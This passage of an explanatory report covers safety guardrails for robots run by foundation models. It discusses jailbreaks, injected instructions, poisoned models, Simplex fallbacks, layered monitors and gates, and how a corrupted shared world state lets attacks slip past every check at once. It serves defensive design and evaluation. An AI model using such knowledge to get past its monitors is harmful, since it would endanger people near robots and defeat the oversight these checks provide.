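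Researchers also choose subjects that are practical to study. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the interest in sensors and actions to the popularity of VLAs and to results there being relatively easy to measure. Researchers can test a printed pattern in thousands of simulated trials, but they need a company's permission to test an attack through its cloud accounts. The number of papers on an attack surface therefore reflects convenience as well as concern, and is weak evidence of the danger.

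Chu points out that academic searches miss hacker conferences, companies' security notices and reports from professional testers. Several of the Unitree flaws first became public outside academic papers. Chu's count also includes only published defences, and companies may use others they have never described.

The counts also depend on how each paper is classified. For Gong and colleagues' paper, at least two authors reviewed each ambiguous case that crossed layers. Chu coded all 116 papers alone and did not formally test whether another person would have chosen the same labels. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether an altered image given to a VLA attacks the sensors, the reasoning or the action interface.

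### What incidents and tests would add

Incident records could supply the two quantities missing from the earlier risk formula, which are how often attacks succeed through each weakness and how much damage they do. To help with placement, each record would need to include where the attack entered, which safeguards were on its path and what they did. The data would also need to include the number of robots in use, since 20 incidents among 1,000 robots are far more worrying than 20 among a million. It would need to cover attacks that a safeguard stopped as well, because otherwise there would be the least evidence about the safeguards that work best.

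Such records would still have gaps. A hospital might blame a software fault for a redirected parcel and never suspect a false notice. Gong and colleagues warn that robots often lack the logs and update histories that investigators need to trace a failure to its source. Reports under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act could eventually help, if authorities publish enough detail about where attacks entered.

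Tests on deployed robots could provide answers sooner. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring an attack's success separately at the planning and execution stages:

P = attempts that produce the attacker's plan / all attempts

E = attempts that produce the attacker's physical result / all attempts

As an invented example, suppose testers show a robot 100 false signs, and it adopts the attacker's plan 60 times and carries it out 15 times. Then P = 0.60, E = 0.15 and E/P = 0.25, so three quarters of the bad plans failed between the planner and the physical result. The testers would next have to find out whether an action filter stopped the robot or the robot just dropped the object, because a more skilful model could remove the protection that comes from clumsiness.

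Liu and colleagues also want tests to cover every main attack route on the same tasks. These routes include direct requests, signs, altered sensor data, false world states, poisoned memories, manipulated commands and messages from other robots. Running ordinary tasks alongside the attacks would show how often each safeguard stops legitimate work. With such results for several products, engineers could compare the routes by how often attacks succeed, which a count of papers does not measure.

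## The proposal to put independent guardrails at several layers

None of the safeguards in the earlier cases covers every route to the motors, so an obvious answer is to install several. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (February 2026), Kim, Chen and colleagues argue that robots run by foundation models need several safeguards whenever they work in open-ended surroundings. Their position paper proposes a design but reports no experiments. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, a group that includes all five researchers behind RoboGuard, also call for layered guardrails that take account of context in *Beyond alignment* (2026).

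### The argument and its premises

Kim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safety. Action safety means staying within physical limits, such as joint ranges and distances from obstacles. Decision safety means choosing actions that make sense in context, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Human-centred safety means behaving in ways that people can predict and that match what they want. The argument then runs as follows:

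1. Training cannot guarantee safe behaviour in new conditions. Catastrophic failures are rare in training data, and if an aligned model fails anyway, nothing outside it stops the unsafe action.
2. Physical filters cannot judge meaning. A filter can prevent a collision while a robot hands over a knife, but it can't tell whether handing over the knife is dangerous in that situation.
3. Components that judge meaning cannot enforce physical limits in real time. A language model may recognise a bad plan, but it is too slow to correct a moving arm, and an attacker may deceive it.
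4. The robot therefore needs monitors that are separate from its foundation model, a decision gate that can reject plans, and an action gate that can change motor commands.

The earlier cases support the first three steps. Jailbreaks got an aligned planner to comply with most harmful requests, a collision filter would have let the hospital robot take medicine to the wrong station, and RoboGuard needed several seconds per task.

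The fourth step is weaker. The premises show that each kind of safeguard leaves a gap when used alone, but not that combining the safeguards closes the gaps or that every robot has all of these gaps. For example, a fenced-off arm that accepts only a few typed commands may not need a component that judges meaning.

### Safety inside the model, or one external check

One rival view puts safety in the model itself, through alignment or safety training. The model usually has the most information about the task, and a robot that has learned to avoid a lit stove doesn't need a filter to keep it away. Ball and colleagues, who proved limits on external filters, concluded that judgement has to be part of the model. Kim and colleagues accept that alignment improves typical behaviour but object that it creates no boundary between the model's decisions and the motors. This objection is stronger for robots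 because models that refuse a request in text sometimes carry it out with a robot arm.

The other rival proposal is a single external check. One small check adds less delay than several and is easier to inspect, a property Anderson required of a reference monitor. Kim and colleagues reply that such checks usually cover only one kind of safety. A motion filter needs unsafe states defined in advance, and a component that judges plans can't guarantee that they will be carried out safely. A component that learns people's preferences has no fixed rule to enforce, because those preferences are ambiguous and change.

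### The Simplex design

The single-check view has a well-developed form that is older than today's foundation models. In the Simplex architecture, a simple trusted controller takes over from a complex one before the complex one can cause harm. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while it was running. It has three parts:

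- a high-performance controller, which does the job well but has no safety guarantee
- a safe controller, which is simple enough to trust
- a monitor, which decides which of the two controls the machine

For the ground robot, the high-performance controller could be the language model and its skill library, and the safe controller could be a short program that brakes. The safe controller doesn't need to be able to deliver anything. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this difference in ability as fundamental to Simplex.

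The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent harm. Suppose the robot travels at speed v, the switch takes τ seconds and the brakes slow the robot at a rate a. The robot then needs a stopping distance of:

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

With a switching time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s has a stopping distance of d = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m. At 2 m/s, d = 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 m. A monitor that triggers only when the robot is half a metre from a person is too late at either speed.

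Simplex can work against a jailbroken planner as well as a faulty one, because its monitor works the same way whatever the cause of the complex controller's misbehavior. The monitor does need a correct distance, however. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) applied the design to a driving VLA in a simulator, with a rule-based planner as the safe controller. That planner received the exact positions of other road users from the simulator, a source no real car has, so an attack on the car's cameras could not have given it false positions.

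Simplex also does little for the hospital robot, because a safe trip to the wrong nurse station would never trigger the switch. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that work in this tradition mainly protects the vehicle, for example from collisions, and does not check whether a command fits the mission.

### Monitors, a decision gate and an action gate

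Kim and colleagues keep an outside component that can intervene, but divide its work between monitors and two gates. The monitors examine the outputs of perception, planning and control, ideally through separate channels, such as an extra sensor, and send risk estimates to the gates. The decision gate blocks unsuitable plans and asks the planner for a new one or the user for clarification. The action gate adjusts motion commands, for example with a control barrier function, and is the last check before the motors.

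The gates are meant to coordinate. In one example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze, still holding the pan. In the proposed design, the monitor responds to the danger by increasing the required clearance around the child from 0.3 m to 1.0 m. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can maintain that distance, so the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

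This coordination would avoid a dangerous stop but make the gates less independent, because an attacker who hid the child from the monitor would defeat both gates at once.

A flat VLA produces no plan for the decision gate to check, so the design relies mostly on the action gate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this gives only limited protection against bad decisions. The design would therefore do little to stop the poisoned VLA that moves a cup instead of a bowl.

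### A runtime governance layer in simulation

In April 2026, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, presented a related design and tested it in simulation. The robot's planner cannot command the motors directly. It can only request a packaged skill, such as grasping an object, whose description lists the permissions it needs, its risk and whether the robot can undo it. Four components then handle the request:

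1. Capability admission decides whether the robot may use the skill in its current environment.
2. The policy guard checks details such as force and location. It can allow, modify or refuse the request, or refer it to a person.
3. The execution watcher looks for violations while the robot moves.
4. The recovery manager decides whether to retry, undo the action, stop or hand over control.

A human override interface handles approvals, and an audit layer records every decision.

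The simulated robot was an arm on a mobile base. The researchers ran 1,000 trials per task with each method, in four environments with different rules. Half the trials included an unauthorised request, such as one involving a forbidden zone. The other half began with a permitted action and then introduced a violation, such as excessive force or a person coming too close.

The full system blocked 96.2% of unauthorised requests, as did the researchers' own versions of RoboGuard and AutoRT, which screens proposed tasks against a written "constitution". Once the robot was moving, the full system detected 61.3% of violations, and the robot continued unsafely after 22.2% of them. The other two systems detected none. The full system also recovered from 90.7% of failures, compared with 38.3% for the RoboGuard version.

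Much of this result followed from the simulation's settings. The researchers chose the watcher's chance of detecting a violation in advance, between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the environment, with an average of 0.60. A detection rate near 61% was therefore almost inevitable. The other two systems detected nothing because they had no watcher. The full system refused no legitimate requests, but the simulation had an unusually clear line between permitted and forbidden actions, and Qin and colleagues expect false refusals in real use.

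The monitor detected a person coming too close just 24.8% of the time, because it checked for people only in the environment designated as shared with humans.

Qin and colleagues also prove that, if the motors accept commands only from the governance layer, no request can reach them without passing capability admission and the policy guard. The Unitree Go2 would not meet that condition, because its phone app has a separate path to the controller.

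### Removing one component at a time

Qin and colleagues then repeated the test with one component missing each time:

| Component removed | Unauthorised requests blocked | Violations detected | Failures recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 58.5% | 93.0% |
| Capability admission | 50.9% | 58.4% | 91.2% |
| Policy guard | 56.7% | 61.1% | 92.2% |
| Execution watcher | 97.2% | 0% | 89.9% |
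| Recovery manager | 97.2% | 57.8% | 31.1% |
| Human override | 79.3% | 60.5% | 91.6% |

Removing each guardrail mainly worsened one result. Even capability admission and the policy guard, which both block unauthorised requests, overlapped little. Removing capability admission let through another 46% of these requests, and removing the policy guard let through another 41%.

The components therefore handle different tasks and rarely back one another up. Kim and colleagues recommend the same arrangement, with modules whose responsibilities do not overlap. Such modules are easier to test and replace, but if an attack gets past the one module responsible for stopping it, there may be no other check that can detect it.

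*LabGuard* (2026), which turns written laboratory rules into checks on a robot, tested each module alone. In a simulated pouring task with a deliberately weak controller, the robot averaged 2.8 violations per run and a 10% success rate without a safeguard. It averaged 0.9 violations and 30% success with only an action filter, and 0.6 violations and 40% success with the full system. The action filter alone provided most of the benefit, which supports the case for a single well-placed check against physical hazards like these.

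*LEASH* provides some evidence from simulation and a real robot arm. One gate checks the instruction, another checks each proposed action, and a third checks operations that may be irreversible, such as opening the gripper, just before they happen. In simulation, the gates and a shared safety policy reduced harmful outcomes from 11.2% to 0% when GPT-6 Astra was the planner, and from 61.2% to 12.7% with the weaker GPT-6 Luna. On the real arm, four of five planners caused no harm in 13 runs each. This is a small sample, since a robot that caused harm in 20% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 13 runs without causing harm.

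The researchers judged it too expensive to fully test the system with each part removed, so they examined the logs instead. In simulation, the first gate stopped about half of the unsafe goals, and the planner, which had the same safety policy, refused the rest. The experiments also provide more evidence about accidents than about attacks. Only 12 of the 92 simulated tasks and two of the 13 physical ones contained injected instructions, and the stronger planners followed only one of those instructions even without the gates.

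### When checks share a weakness

Several checks that can all recognise the same attack should protect much better than one, provided that their mistakes are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) sets out the usual reasoning, in which the failure probabilities of the safeguards multiply. If three checks on a robot each miss 10% of attacks, the chance that all three miss the same one is:

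0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 = 0.1%

Now suppose all three checks rely on the same world state, and 5% of attacks corrupt it so that a dangerous action looks safe. All three checks pass those attacks. For the other 95%, each check still misses 10% independently:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

The shared world state makes the joint miss rate about 50 times higher. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, likewise argues that when protective barriers of any kind are each reliable, even a small shared cause of failure can account for most of the remaining risk.

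Some obvious improvements barely help. A fourth check with the same weakness reduces the miss rate only to 5.01%. Making each of the three checks ten times better still leaves it at 5.00%. Giving one check its own sensor works far better. If that check misses 10% of the attacks that corrupt the shared world state, the result is:

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00595, or about 0.6%

The 5% also isn't fixed, because an attacker who discovers the shared weakness can exploit it every time, and the three checks then offer no protection. The robot might not show any sign of trouble. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a system that keeps running with high confidence while acting on an invalid state.

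### How independent real checks are

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks on software agents miss the same actions. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. Both judges missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their mistakes were independent. A rule-based check missed 13.4% on its own, but it and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent checks.

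Using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage. Two judges might fail together because they learned from similar data or because some cases are hard for any judge, and Yang could not separate these explanations. The rule-based check missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a field its rules did not cover. The test included no attacks adapted to the checks, so a determined attacker might find more shared failures.

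More capable models may not solve the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many failed in the same way. It also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Kim and colleagues list shared failures as a limitation of their proposal, since foundation models from different suppliers may share training data and design choices.

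Some evidence suggests that checks at several stages can resist an attacker who adapts. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), attackers could see how each system had reached its decisions. This raised their success rate against RoboGuard from 5.71% to 10.00%. The paper's own system, RuleGraph, spreads its checks over several stages, and the attackers found no instruction that passed them all. These attacks used instructions, so they do not show what would happen if someone corrupted the world state that the stages rely on.

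Using different models is therefore not enough to make guardrails independent. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor, because copies of the same component can share design faults. Power supplies, processors and timing also matter, according to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026). For the hospital robot, a fixed rule using a laser distance sensor would probably add more protection than a second language model using the same camera.

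### False stops and delay

Every additional check can also stop legitimate work. If three checks each wrongly stop 2% of valid tasks, and their errors are independent, the share they stop together is:

1 − 0.98³ = 0.059, or 5.9%

A robot with 100 valid deliveries a day would fail to complete about six. It would miss fewer deliveries if the checks tended to wrongly stop the same ones, but checks that similar could also miss the same attacks.

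The designer could require at least two of the three checks to flag an action before the robot stops. If their errors are independent, false stops would fall to about 0.1%, but missed attacks would rise from 0.1% to 2.8%. Voting also makes sense only if all three checks can detect the same danger. An authorisation gate should be able to block a wrong destination even if the collision filter flags nothing.

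Checking every action creates more opportunities for error. If a task has ten actions and a check wrongly rejects 2% of them, it will interrupt 18% of valid tasks at least once. But an interruption doesn't have to end the task. LEASH returns a rejected action to the planner, which can try another. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra's rate of safe success rose from 79.0% to 80.8% with LEASH.

Delay depends heavily on the type of checker. In early tests of LEASH, a general-purpose language model took about 20 seconds per review, and each task needed ten or more reviews. The researchers switched to a faster model that only gives scores, and the gates and policy then increased the average task time by 1.7%, from 245 to 249 seconds. Qin and colleagues report that their rule checks took less than a microsecond before each action, but estimate that passing messages through ROS 2 would add 100 to 500 microseconds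 per call.

A robot moving at 0.7 m/s would travel 14 metres during a 20-second review. Slow checks must therefore finish before the robot starts moving, or it must slow down while it waits. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate could apply cautious limits until the decision gate has finished.

### Where each check runs and who controls it

The table shows one possible arrangement for the hospital delivery robot. The time limits are illustrative.

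| Check | Where it runs | Time limit | If no answer arrives | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan judge | Hospital server | 10 seconds | Do not start the plan | Safety team |
| Authorisation gate | Robot | 0.1 seconds | Reject the action | Safety team; operators may sign new missions |
| Action filter | Separate controller on the robot | 0.01 seconds | Use the fallback | Manufacturer, through a signed update |
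| Human approval | Operator's screen | 2 minutes | Wait in a safe place | Hospital management |

The action filter and the fallback have to run on the robot because an attacker can jam the network. The plan judge can run elsewhere if the robot rejects any plan for which it gets no reply. Qin and colleagues also default to refusal if their governance layer crashes, but warn that halting everything could itself cause failures when time is short.

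Overrides need limits too. An operator may have a good reason to approve a new nurse station, but not to remove the minimum distance from people. If a single account can change every check, whoever steals its password can disable them all. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists shared authority, along with shared sensors and clocks, as a common cause of failure. Separate permissions for each check reduce this risk but slow urgent repairs.

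The last choice is the fallback. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) describes how it can fail if the robot detects the danger too late or if the fallback doesn't suit the load and surroundings. Because stopping can itself be dangerous, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends moving to whichever state carries the least risk for the task. The delivery robot might stop where it is in a wide corridor, but if it is blocking an emergency exit, it might clear the doorway before stopping.

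To clear the doorway, the robot needs the doorway's location. If that location comes from the same corrupted world state that triggered the fallback, the robot may drive into someone. A short movement guided by the laser sensor and bumper switches would be safer, and testers can check whether it works by disconnecting the camera and the map before triggering the fallback.
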